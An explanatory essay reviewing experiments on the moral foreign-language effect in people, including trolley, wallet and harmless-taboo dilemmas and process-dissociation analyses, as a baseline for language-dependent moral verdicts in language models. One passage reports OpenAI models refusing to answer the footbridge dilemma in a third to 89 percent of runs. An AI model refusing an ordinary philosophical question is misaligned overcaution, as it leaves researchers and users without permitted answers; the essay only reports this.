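# The foreign-language effect in human moral judgment as a baseline for AI

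## The same moral question in two languages

The moral foreign-language effect is the reported tendency of people to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas in a foreign language than in their native one. A utilitarian answer, roughly, accepts a harm for the sake of a better total outcome. In the standard demonstration, students who, for example, grew up speaking Spanish and learned English at school read about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. They imagine standing on a footbridge over the track next to a heavy man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it, which will kill him but save the five. Some students read this in Spanish and others in English. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported that students chose to push more often when reading in their foreign language.

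A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also give a different moral verdict when the same question is asked in another language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) put the same moral questions to 13 models in six languages, including English and Spanish, and found that the judgments diverged substantially. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) had already explicitly asked whether models have a foreign-language effect of their own. Comparing models with people on this is difficult, mostly because of the details of the dilemmas, the people and the models.

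### Pushing the man and pulling the lever

The case on the bridge is the footbridge dilemma. In its companion, the switch dilemma, the same trolley is heading for the same five people, and a lever will divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) credits the switch dilemma to the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) and the footbridge dilemma to Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976). In both, one death would save five people. Yet most people would pull the lever but would not push the man, and children already answer this way by the age of four, according to research cited in *How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015).

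Pulling and pushing are both utilitarian answers, because utilitarianism ranks actions by how much good they do overall, and one death is better than five. Declining to do either is the deontological answer. Deontology holds that people have rights and duties, such as the duty not to kill, that a better overall outcome does not simply override.

Psychologists also classify dilemmas as personal, where the harm comes through direct physical contact, as on the footbridge, or impersonal, where it does not, as at the switch. But the two trolley cases differ in other ways too. The man on the bridge is the means of rescue, because the trolley won't stop without his body on the track, whereas the plan at the switch would work even better if the worker on the side track jumped clear. Pushing a stranger to his death would also be harder to explain to the police than pulling a switch. So if a change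 of language moves answers on the footbridge but not at the switch, physical contact is only one possible reason.

In this literature, "more utilitarian" mostly means giving more yes answers, but one such answer does not make someone a utilitarian. Utilitarianism requires impartial concern for everybody's good, and a person who simply minds killing less than most people do will also say yes to pushing the man. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, points to work by Guy Kahane and colleagues in which utilitarian-seeming answers went along with egocentric or even antisocial attitudes. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured acceptance of instrumental harm (hurting some people in order to help others) separately from impartial beneficence (caring about everyone's welfare equally). The language models in that study tended to reject instrumental harm strongly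 and endorse impartial beneficence strongly. A model like that would refuse to push the man while agreeing with much of what utilitarians believe.

### Whom the experiments test, and how

A native language is the one a person grew up speaking. A foreign language is one they learned later, usually in a classroom. Studies usually test people who know both in this way, called late bilinguals. In the first experiment by Costa and colleagues, participants had started the foreign language at 14 on average, and the researchers excluded 16 people who turned out to have grown up with it. Early bilinguals acquire both languages in childhood. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues tested early, highly proficient bilinguals in Catalan and Spanish and found no foreign-language effect, perhaps because neither language was very foreign to them.

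Proficiency is separate from age of learning, since a person can begin at 14 and become fluent. Proficiency seems to matter more for some dilemmas than others. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, found that it rarely changed responses to impersonal dilemmas but did affect responses to personal ones.

Researchers can give each language to different people or test the same people in both. With different people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a gap between their answers suggests an effect of language. Costa and colleagues assigned individuals at random in their first experiment. In their second, they gave each classroom a single language, which is easier to run but somewhat weaker, because classes can differ in ways unrelated to language. Testing the same people twice removes those differences, but a student who answered the footbridge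 dilemma in Spanish on Monday will recognise it in English on Tuesday and may repeat her answer to be consistent.

The two designs also yield different measurements. Testing different people in each language gives only a rate shift, the difference in percentage points between how often an answer occurs in one language and in the other. Testing the same judge in both languages also gives a flip rate, the share of cases on which that judge's verdict changes. If 100 people answer a question in both languages, and 20 move from no to yes while 20 move from yes to no, the rate shift is zero but the flip rate is 40 percent. A study that finds no rate shift has therefore not shown that language leaves individual verdicts unchanged.

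The human research often refers to preregistration and standardised effect sizes. Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, so that they cannot choose an analysis afterwards because it gave a favourable result. A standardised effect size expresses a difference relative to the spread of the answers, so readers can compare studies that used different scales, such as the ten-point ratings of wrongness that Geipel and colleagues collected.

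### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The text is in many languages, and English usually has the largest share. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) cites several studies in which models vary in quality between languages and often do best in English. People often learn their native language at home and a foreign one in a classroom, but a model learns Spanish the same way it learns English, from less text. The human distinction between native and foreign languages therefore doesn't fit models well.

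Developers then train the model to answer in ways they approve of. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) describes two methods. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people write examples of good conversations and their preferences guide further training. For Claude, Anthropic added Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own responses against a written set of principles. Such training probably affects answers about killing, and it may explain why some models decline to answer at all. Pfeffer and colleagues sent the footbridge dilemma 1,000 times to OpenAI's o1-mini, since retired, and got refusals a third of the time, which they attributed mostly to content restrictions. Himmelreich sent the same prompt to o3-mini, its closest successor, and got refusals 89 percent of the time.

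Refusals make it harder to compare models with people, because a student filling in a questionnaire in class nearly always picks one of the two options. To avoid refusals, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote the beginning of the answer themselves, up to the words "it should save", and left the model to finish the sentence. Most models then make a choice most of the time, but it may differ from the one a user would see after asking in the ordinary way.

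When models do answer, they often follow the human pattern on the two trolley cases. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models endorsed pulling the lever and six rejected pushing the man. Single answers like these can mislead, though, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Pfeffer and colleagues gave GPT-4o the switch dilemma 1,000 times in identical words. It answered yes 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent of the time, and the rest of its answers were evasions or refusals. Although these results somewhat resemble a survey of a divided public, they all come from one system, and Himmelreich warns that such samples break the independence that the usual statistical tests assume.

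One advantage of models as experimental subjects is that a researcher can prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) did this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* by starting a new conversation before each question. A researcher can do the same when switching languages, then measure how often the verdict flips. Some flips will be random, so the researcher also needs to know how often the verdict changes when the language stays the same.

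Some models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, either because their developers built them to or because the prompt tells them to. For these models, the input language, in which the dilemma is presented, can differ from the reasoning language, in which the model is instructed to write its reasoning. Most studies have changed both together or varied only the language of the prompt, but *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varies them separately. Even then, the reasoning language is only the language of the visible text. The computation inside the model may not run in that language, or in any human language.

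### Why a change of language can serve as a test

An arithmetic problem has a correct answer that examiners can check in any language, but philosophers still disagree about the footbridge dilemma after half a century. A researcher who scored "do not push" as correct would only be measuring how often respondents agreed with her.

The principle of description invariance, that equivalent descriptions of a situation should get equivalent judgments, avoids this problem. Geipel and colleagues take it from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman and apply it to translation, so that the same story should get the same moral reaction in either language. If a model judges in English that pushing the man is permissible and in Spanish that it is not, at least one verdict is mistaken, and we can know this without knowing which. Consistent verdicts don't show that a model is right, however, because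 it could make the same mistake in every language.

With people, the inference takes one more step when each student answers in only one language, because no student has contradicted herself. But if languages were assigned at random, a reliable gap between the groups means that some students would have answered differently in the other language.

All of this depends on the descriptions being equivalent and on the judge understanding both. Costa and colleagues stated the second condition themselves, and in their first experiment they excluded 41 people who had not understood the scenario. To check equivalence, they used back-translation, in which a translator turns the foreign version back into the original language so that researchers can look for changes in meaning. Agarwal and colleagues did much the same in testing models, using machine translation and inspecting the results by hand.

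A faithful translation can still bring in extra assumptions. Geipel and colleagues suggest that people who read a dilemma in a foreign language may picture foreigners on the track, while people who read it in their native language may picture compatriots. If so, the two groups are judging slightly different cases. The complication is larger for a model, because a question in Spanish is some evidence of who is asking and which community's norms they live under. That might be a good reason to answer differently on matters such as divorce or euthanasia. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) argue in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* that whether consistency across languages counts as robustness or distortion depends on the domain. The footbridge dilemma seems to justify less variation between languages than most questions, because it is hard to see what switching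 to Spanish could reveal about the man on the bridge.

A gap between languages also needs to be compared with the variation within one language. Himmelreich asked every question in English, and the verdicts still varied widely. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered yes to pushing in at most 7 percent of runs when the question was "Should I push?" and in 92 percent when the question was whether pushing is morally permissible. Himmelreich treats these wordings as equivalent, which is debatable, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. His other example avoids this problem because the model version and prompt stayed the same. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever in 30 percent of runs on one day and in 14 percent nine days later. A 16-point gap between English and Spanish would be no larger than the gap between those two dates.

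Comparing models with people raises two questions. The first is whether their shifts are alike. A model that changes its verdict between English and Spanish might shift in the same direction as late bilinguals, on the same dilemmas and for related reasons, or it might merely be unstable. The second is whether the likeness would matter. One could argue that it is unfair to fault a model for an inconsistency that educated adults share, or that a human weakness is a poor standard for a system that advises millions of people. The human effect can also be good or bad. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), using a foreign language sometimes reduces emotionally driven bias and sometimes makes people less sensitive to social norms, with worse results.

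## Experiments that found more utilitarian answers in a foreign language

Costa and colleagues predicted that people would give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language because they react less emotionally in one. Emotional phrases, for example, raise the electrical conductance of the skin (a sign of arousal) less in a foreign language than in a native one. If revulsion stops most people from pushing the man off the footbridge, then a language that dulls revulsion should lead more of them to push. Costa and colleagues made this prediction knowing that earlier research gave good reasons to expect the opposite. People had given fewer utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas when they were under stress or had a second mental task to do, and reading in a foreign language is hard work and can be stressful.

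### Four language groups on the footbridge

The 317 people in the first experiment read only the footbridge dilemma, with a cartoon of the scene. They were 21 years old on average and rated their own foreign-language skills near the middle of a five-point scale. Even the consent form and the conversation with the experimenter were in the assigned language. Of those using their native language, 20 percent chose to push the man. Of those using a foreign language, 33 percent did. The gap went the same way in all four language groups, though its size varied a lot:

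| Native language | Foreign language | People | Pushed (native) | Pushed (foreign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| English or Spanish | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |

The Korean and Hebrew results depend on very few people's answers. If half of the 80 Koreans read the dilemma in English, the 7.5 percent who chose to push the man were three students. None of those reading in Korean chose to push him, which Costa and colleagues thought might reflect a cultural prohibition, since other research had found East Asians less likely to choose the utilitarian option in such dilemmas. The Hebrew percentages are consistent with one person out of ten and six out of eight, and the researchers attributed the 65-point gap to the size of the group. Without that group, the overall figures were 21 percent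 and 31 percent, a difference that just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

I would also be a little cautious about the exclusions.

Only the foreign-language packet contained a comprehension check, so the 41 people the researchers removed for misunderstanding the scenario were presumably all in the foreign-language group. Removing careless readers from only one group makes the two groups slightly less alike.

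### Were people answering at random?

In the second, larger experiment, 725 students each answered both the footbridge and switch dilemmas in one language, in an order that varied between students. In the footbridge dilemma, 18 percent chose to push in their native language and 44 percent in the foreign one, a gap twice as large as in the first experiment. Language made little difference in the switch dilemma, where 81 percent chose to pull the lever in their native language and 80 percent in the foreign one.

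Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed success. Two preregistered studies in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) had inconsistent results.

Costa and colleagues included the switch dilemma partly to rule out guessing as an explanation for their first result. People who struggle with a text may guess, and guessing between two options gives 50 percent for each on average. When only a fifth of people would otherwise push, guessing therefore raises the share of utilitarian answers. In the switch dilemma, most people already choose the utilitarian option, so guessing should lower that share.

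Random guessing fits these results badly. For guessing alone to raise the share choosing to push from 18 to 44 percent, about four in five of the foreign-language readers would have to answer at random. If the same proportion guessed in the switch dilemma, the share choosing to flip the switch would fall from 81 to about 56 percent, but it fell by only one point.

Another kind of careless answer is harder to exclude with these figures. People unsure of a text might lean towards yes, which would raise the share who say yes to pushing but hardly change the share at the switch, where four in five already say yes. Costa and colleagues took the flat result at the switch as a sign that language matters only for emotional dilemmas, but they noted that it could also be a ceiling effect, meaning that the figure was already too high to rise much.

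In other samples, acceptance of hitting the switch had more room to rise. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, gave both dilemmas to Chinese students, and 56.5 percent accepted hitting the switch in Chinese against 56.7 percent in English. A ceiling cannot explain the lack of difference, and a habit of saying yes in English should have raised the English figure. Among their Italian students, however, acceptance rose from 54 percent in Italian to 68 percent in a foreign language, though the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of about a hundred. Combining their three studies gave a standardised effect of 0.11 for the switch dilemma, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.29. Geipel and colleagues interpreted this as no effect, but the interval is also consistent with a small one. For the footbridge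 dilemma, the combined effect was 0.52.

When Corey, Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) repeated the second experiment with Spanish students in *Our Moral Choices Are Foreign to Us*, they did find a significant rise in utilitarian answers to the switch dilemma, from 74 to 87 percent. The answers moved away from 50 percent, which is more evidence against guessing. The result also makes it harder to claim that a foreign language affects only the footbridge dilemma.

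### Foreignness or culture

People might push the man more often in a foreign language because of the culture they associate with it. Costa and colleagues considered the possibility that Spanish reminds people of collectivist norms, which could lead them to put the common good above one man's rights. The English speakers who read in Spanish in the first experiment could have pushed more often for this reason rather than because Spanish was foreign to them.

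The second experiment separated the two possibilities by testing native speakers of both languages in both languages. These are the percentages who chose to push:

| | Read in English | Read in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Each group chose to push more often in whichever language was foreign to it. If Spanish itself encouraged pushing, the right-hand column would be higher in both rows. Averaged over the two groups, using the foreign language added 25 points, while using Spanish rather than English made a difference of only 3 points, in the opposite direction from what the collectivist explanation predicts. This is probably the most persuasive result in the paper, because any explanation based on what English or Spanish stands for would have to work in opposite ways for the two groups.

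The comparison does not rule out every social explanation. For a Spanish student, English may bring foreigners to mind, as well as being harder to read. The comparison also covers only two European languages, and both groups were university students.

### Fluency and understanding

If foreignness is responsible, the effect should shrink as people become more fluent. Costa and colleagues split the foreign-language readers in the second experiment into those who rated their proficiency above average and those who rated it below. The less proficient group chose to push 32 percentage points more often than native-language readers, and the more proficient group 20 points more often. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it relied on students' ratings of their own skills.

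The less proficient half's rate of 50 percent (18 plus 32 points) is exactly what guessing would produce. But if that half had guessed on both dilemmas, the total at the switch would have been about 75 percent even if everyone in the other half had pulled the lever, and it was actually 80 percent.

The researchers also gave some of the students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the foreign language, 60 percent solved at least one, compared with 47 percent in the native language. Costa and colleagues took this as evidence that the foreign-language readers understood what they read. That seems fair, but it is odd that people would reason better in a language they know less well. Because whole classrooms were assigned to a language, the foreign-language classes may have happened to contain stronger students.

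Geipel and colleagues checked comprehension with a question that had no moral content, about whether to take a train or a less reliable bus to a meeting. Their Italian students gave the sensible answer 87 percent of the time in Italian and 92 percent of the time in a foreign language. The researchers also found that lower proficiency was associated with more acceptance of pushing. But they assigned everyone in the native-language group the maximum proficiency score before calculating the correlation, so it partly reflects the difference between the two language groups. It is therefore weaker evidence about fluency than the comparison by Costa and colleagues, which included only foreign-language readers.

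### Three explanations

Costa and colleagues favoured the explanation that people react less emotionally in a foreign language. They relied on a dual-process theory of moral judgment, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which a quick emotional reaction makes us reluctant to push the man, while slower, controlled thinking leads us to count the lives. If the emotional reaction is weaker, people will more often decide by the number of lives saved. The reaction is probably weaker because of how people learn a foreign language. In the University of Chicago's *Using a foreign language changes moral decisions*, Sayuri Hayakawa, one of the researchers, contrasts a native language, which a child learns as part of a family and culture, with a foreign one learned in a classroom.

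A related explanation is psychological distance. Hayakawa, Costa and colleagues suggest in *Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices* that a foreign language may lead people to see a situation more abstractly, and so to attend more to ends than to means. In the footbridge dilemma, that would mean attending more to saving five lives than to pushing someone off the bridge.

Another possibility is that people think harder in a foreign language. Because reading takes more time and effort, they might conclude that a problem needs care, and thinking carefully might lead them to favour saving five people over one. Hayakawa and colleagues describe a way to tell this apart from weaker emotion. More deliberation should reduce every kind of mistake that careful thought can correct, including mistakes in formal logic, while weaker emotion alone should reduce only emotional mistakes, such as being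 unable to give up on something already paid for.

The Cognitive Reflection Test gives mixed evidence on this. The higher scores in the foreign language fit the idea that people were thinking harder. But among students who solved none of the three problems, presumably because they were not deliberating much, the foreign language still raised the share who chose to push by 27 percentage points, almost the same as in the whole sample. So extra deliberation is at least not the whole explanation.

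Geipel and colleagues proposed that a foreign language reduces people's access to moral and social norms. We learn most rules of conduct as children, in our native language, and memories come back more easily in the language we formed them in. The rules adults teach mostly forbid particular acts. In one analysis they cite, 99 percent of what adults said to children about rules of conduct was of this kind. A person reading in English as a foreign language may know that pushing people is wrong, but the rule comes to mind less readily.

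This would explain why the footbridge is special, because children learn a rule against pushing people but none against flipping switches. However, flipping the switch kills a man, and there is certainly a rule against killing. Geipel and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume people recognise flipping a switch as killing less automatically. That assumption is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

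### Whether weaker emotion accounts for the answers

Costa and colleagues inferred weaker emotion from earlier research without measuring it. Geipel and colleagues measured it, after confirming the basic effect with 105 Italian students. In Italian, 13 percent accepted pushing the man, compared with 36 percent in German and 43 percent in English.

One study measured emotion in 152 Chinese students, who read dilemmas in Chinese or English and then rated how upset, worried and sad each one had made them. The share who accepted pushing was 9.7 percent in Chinese and 22.2 percent in English. Average distress was lower in English, as the emotional explanation requires, at 4.88 on a seven-point scale against 5.38 in Chinese.

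But distress fell by about the same amount in both dilemmas, while only the answers about the footbridge changed. The switch dilemma was also slightly more distressing than the footbridge (5.30 against 4.96), which counts against the view that the footbridge is the more emotional case. The version of the switch dilemma that Geipel and colleagues used may have added to the distress, since it made the reader the trolley's driver.

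They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. If English makes pushing seem more acceptable by making people less upset, then less upset students should find it more acceptable, and the gap between languages should shrink among students who were equally upset. The students had also rated the push from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), and English raised the average rating from 1.44 to 2.84. The part of that 1.4-point rise explained by lower distress was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and probably no more than about a tenth of a point.

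This is good but inconclusive evidence against the simplest emotional explanation. The students rated their feelings after they had judged the case, so the ratings may partly reflect how they felt about their own answers. The ratings may also understate how much emotion has fallen, a problem Geipel and colleagues discuss in their other paper. Words like "disgusted" feel weaker in a foreign language, so people tend to pick a higher number to express the same feeling.

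Physiological measurements avoid the problem with words, but they also complicate the emotional explanation. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* describes a study in which Catherine Caldwell-Harris and Ayşe Ayçiçeği-Dinn recorded skin conductance while people rated selfish and ethical statements. In a foreign language, people agreed more with the selfish statements, and their arousal differed less between the two kinds of statement, but it was higher overall. The researchers suggest that the effort and anxiety of using a foreign language may overwhelm the gut feelings that normally guide moral judgment. If so, "less emotional" is a poor description of these people.

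### The lost wallet and the crying baby

Geipel and colleagues tested whether the effect is limited to personal dilemmas by giving German speakers two further cases, in either German or English. In the lost-wallet dilemma, you have fallen on hard times and find a wallet containing several hundred euros. The owner is clearly rich, and you consider returning the wallet without the cash. In the crying-baby dilemma, you and other villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when your baby starts to cry. Unless you smother the baby, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby.

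The wallet case is impersonal and fairly mild, but it involves an obvious violation of a norm. The baby case is personal and extremely emotional. On the same seven-point scale of permissibility, the averages were:

| Dilemma | German (native) | English (foreign) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.53 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Lost wallet | 1.90 | 2.42 | 0.52 |
| Crying baby | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.45 |
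| Switch | 3.67 | 3.87 | 0.20 |

The increases for the footbridge and wallet dilemmas were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Geipel and colleagues concluded that the effect was present for the wallet and absent for the baby. They explained its absence by arguing that the baby will die whatever you do, so smothering it is the better option by any standard.

This explanation isn't really needed to account for the figures. The rise for the baby dilemma was nearly as large as the other two, and missed significance because the answers varied more. Geipel and colleagues also tested directly whether the influence of language differed between the four dilemmas, and found no sign that it did. But with only 72 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence about which dilemmas are exempt from the effect.

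In the wallet dilemma, Geipel and colleagues classed keeping the money as the answer that favours outcomes, but the question asked whether it was appropriate to keep it "in order to have more money for yourself". Most people who keep a stranger's money are not thinking about the total good, though a committed utilitarian might argue that a poor person needs the cash more than a rich one does. If people find keeping it more acceptable in a foreign language, the language is probably weakening their commitment to the rule against theft. A weaker commitment to moral rules could also make people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, without making them more concerned for the five.

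### Acts that harm nobody

The other 2015 paper by Geipel and colleagues used scenarios about acts that most people condemn even though nobody gets hurt, so participants had no numbers of lives to compare. In the scenarios, a man eats his own dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and keep it secret. A student copies answers in an exam without being caught, and a woman cuts up a national flag to clean the toilet. Participants rated each act from 0 (perfectly fine) to 9 (extremely wrong).

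| Participants and acts | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| German speakers, English as foreign language, all four acts | 4.91 | 3.57 |
| Italian speakers, English as foreign language, all four acts | 6.55 | 5.40 |
| Second Italian sample, English as foreign language, dog and incest | 8.47 | 7.75 |
| Second Italian sample, English as foreign language, exam and flag | 5.68 | 5.59 |
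| Italian speakers, German as foreign language, dog, incest, exam and bonus | 7.65 | 6.77 |

The last study replaced the flag case with the bonus case. In it, a manager tries to give a friend all of a bonus that two employees have earned, and fails only because her email gets lost.

People were more lenient in the foreign language in every row, although the difference was negligible for the exam and the flag in the second Italian sample. In that sample, emotion also fell only for the dog and incest cases, where the mediation analysis suggested that weaker emotion explained the leniency. Geipel and colleagues did not find this for the footbridge. But in their last study, participants were more lenient without any general fall in emotion. The evidence for the emotional explanation therefore differs from case to case, even within one group's work.

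The last study also tested whether people deliberate more in a foreign language. Deliberation should make people more confident in their answers, but participants were less confident in the foreign language, averaging 6.07 on a seven-point scale against 6.63 in their native language. Geipel and colleagues also asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. Noah built the ark, so the correct response is that one can't say, and careful readers should notice the error more often. In Italian, 35 percent noticed it, compared with 16 percent in German. The difference fell just short of significance, and the wrong name may be harder to spot in a foreign language for reasons unrelated to deliberation. But neither result suggests that a foreign language made people more careful.

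In the same study, Geipel and colleagues told participants that the stories took place in Italy and involved Italians, so picturing foreigners could not explain the leniency. To check comprehension, they also had participants translate the stories, and found only two mistranslations. They could not rule out that a foreign language makes people generally unsure of themselves, and that unsure people avoid extreme ratings.

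These ratings all measure how severely people judge an act, not whether they would sacrifice one person for five. Leniency about the dog and the siblings is consistent with utilitarianism, because the stories leave out any harm. But the last study also included 15 everyday violations, some of them harmful, such as selling someone a defective car. Participants also judged these less wrong in German than in Italian (an average of 2.67 against 2.94 on a four-point scale), and utilitarianism gives no reason for more leniency toward the harmful ones.

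A yes-or-no answer to the footbridge dilemma doesn't show whether someone cares more about saving the five or less about the rule against killing. The six experiments in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* therefore used process dissociation to estimate concern for outcomes and concern for rules separately.

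## Statistical models that separate concern for outcomes from concern for rules

When more people choose to push the man in a foreign-language version of the dilemma, they may care more about the five people on the track or less about the rule against killing. A standard dilemma can't show which, because saving the five requires breaking the rule.

It also fails to separate moral concerns from willingness to act. In the footbridge and switch dilemmas, the utilitarian answer requires acting and the deontological answer requires doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a variant that reverses this. The man is about to fall off the bridge, and his body will stop the trolley, but you could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who refuses to push the man in the original case but lets him fall in this one is probably not following a rule about protecting him. They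 may just prefer not to act. People often judge harm caused by action as worse than the same harm caused by inaction, and a foreign language could weaken that tendency without changing anyone's views about killing.

### Process dissociation

Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a partial solution, process dissociation, in 2013. The method uses pairs of dilemmas that involve the same harmful act. In the incongruent version, the harm serves the greater good, as in the footbridge dilemma, so it is acceptable by utilitarian standards but not by deontological ones. In the congruent version, the harm does too little good to justify it, so it is unacceptable by both standards.

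One pair is about a police officer who has caught a bomber and wants to know where the remaining bombs are. The officer could hold the bomber's head under water and beat him until he talks. In the incongruent version, the bombs will go off outside cafés and injure people. In the congruent version, they will go off when nobody is around and spray nearby objects with paint. In another pair, a time traveller could kill the young Hitler in one version and, in the other, a man who will one day kidnap a child and release her a week later for a ransom.

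The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with some probability, U. When she does, she rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. The rest of the time, she decides by the moral rule with probability D, and then she rejects the harm in both versions. If neither concern decides the matter, she accepts the harm in both. Her rejection rates in the two versions are therefore:

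R(con) = U + (1 − U) × D

R(inc) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = R(con) − R(inc), and rearranging the second gives D = R(inc) / (1 − U). U is how much more often a person rejects a harm when it does too little good than when it does enough. D is how often they reject a harm when outcomes don't decide their answer.

Here is an invented example of what can happen when a language changes both:

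| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| R(con), rejection where the harm does too little good | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| R(inc), rejection where the harm serves the greater good | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| U, concern for outcomes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| D, concern for rules | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Utilitarian answers to the standard dilemmas | 40% | 45% |

In this example, people using the foreign language care less about both outcomes and rules than the native-language group does. They accept more harm because the drop in concern for rules has the larger effect on their answers. An ordinary study would miss the drop in concern for outcomes because it would use only the incongruent dilemmas. It would find a five-point rise in acceptance of harm and report that people were more utilitarian in the foreign language.

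The two changes can also cancel each other out. If U fell to 0.10 and D to 0.67, the share of utilitarian answers would stay at 40 percent, and the ordinary study would find no effect. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) suggest in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* that this may explain why some studies have found no moral foreign-language effect.

Process dissociation has weaknesses too. A person who says no to every proposed action, perhaps because she dislikes intervening, gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, the same scores as a perfect deontologist. The method also requires researchers to know which acts both theories condemn. Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, dropped a pair of dilemmas about abortion because 78.5 percent of their Italian participants approved of the abortion even in the congruent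 version, where its purpose was to avoid a possible social and economic burden. Most of those who approved presumably didn't think they were breaking a moral rule.

### Six experiments with paired dilemmas

*Thinking More or Feeling Less?* used this method to test whether the foreign-language effect comes from more deliberation, which should raise U, or from weaker emotion, which should lower D. Hayakawa's doctoral dissertation, *Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices* (2017), describes the six experiments in detail. Each participant answered ten pairs of dilemmas, in random order, in either their native language or a foreign one.

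| Experiment | People | Native language | Foreign language | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | German | English | Is it appropriate? |
| 2 | 242 | English | Spanish | Is it appropriate? |
| 3 | 195 | Spanish | English | Is it morally correct, even though the man would die? |
| 4 | 211 | German | English | Is it morally correct, even though the man would die? |
| 5 | 209 | German | English | Would you do it? |
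| 6 | 206 | English | German | Would you do it? |

D was lower in the foreign language in all six experiments, with a combined standardised effect of 0.24. German and English swapped places as the native and foreign language in the fifth and sixth experiments, so the fall in D can't be due to either language in particular. U fell reliably in three experiments and did not reliably rise in any. Its combined fall was 0.25, about as large as the fall in D but much less consistent.

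Later papers describe these results in different ways. Peressotti and colleagues emphasise the fall in D, while Kirova and colleagues count the work among studies in which both concerns fell. The published abstract of *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* mentions only that utilitarian responding did not increase, leaving out that it decreased on average. The fairest summary is that both concerns fell, and that the fall in D was more dependable.

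The experiments also did not reproduce the effect they were meant to explain. On the incongruent dilemmas alone, the kind used in earlier studies, people were no more willing to accept harm in the foreign language (the combined effect was 0.01). Hayakawa suggests that the different dilemmas may be responsible, or that also seeing the congruent versions changed people's answers. Either could be true, but her conclusion that people "are more utilitarian in a foreign language" because they feel less does not fit these participants' answers.

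Muda and colleagues (2018), at another laboratory, found the same pattern when they gave the paired dilemmas to Polish speakers in Polish or English. According to Nadarevic and colleagues, responses to the incongruent dilemmas did not differ between the languages, but both U and D were lower in English.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a foreign language makes people more concerned with the total good by making them think harder. It is weaker evidence that it makes them feel less, because D measures how often people reject harm, not emotion. Hayakawa interprets D as emotional based on the dual-process theory, in which feelings support rules and careful thought supports counting lives. Peressotti and colleagues point to findings that fit this theory badly. For example, alcohol and time pressure interfere with careful thought, but in some studies they have made people give more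 utilitarian answers.

The first two experiments offer a more direct check because participants also completed questionnaires about empathy and enjoyment of thinking, and took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. A mediation analysis in the supplement to *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* attributes 26 percent of the fall in concern for rules (D) to these three measures together in the first experiment and 40 percent in the second, though the first estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lower reported empathy accounted for a little under half of each figure, or perhaps 12 to 18 percent of the total fall. Participants also reported their empathy in the language of the experiment, so their answers are subject to the same problem with emotional words in a foreign language that Geipel and colleagues raised about ratings of distress.

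Other experiments in Hayakawa's dissertation further complicate the emotional explanation. She recorded people's heartbeats while they gambled or made consumer choices, and found that language affected neither heart rate nor its variability. But people pictured scenes less vividly in a foreign language, which partly explained the changes in their judgments. A less vivid picture of the man falling might make pushing him easier even if people are just as physically aroused.

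### A third component for inaction

The CNI model separately estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). To do this, researchers use four versions of each dilemma, varying whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act.

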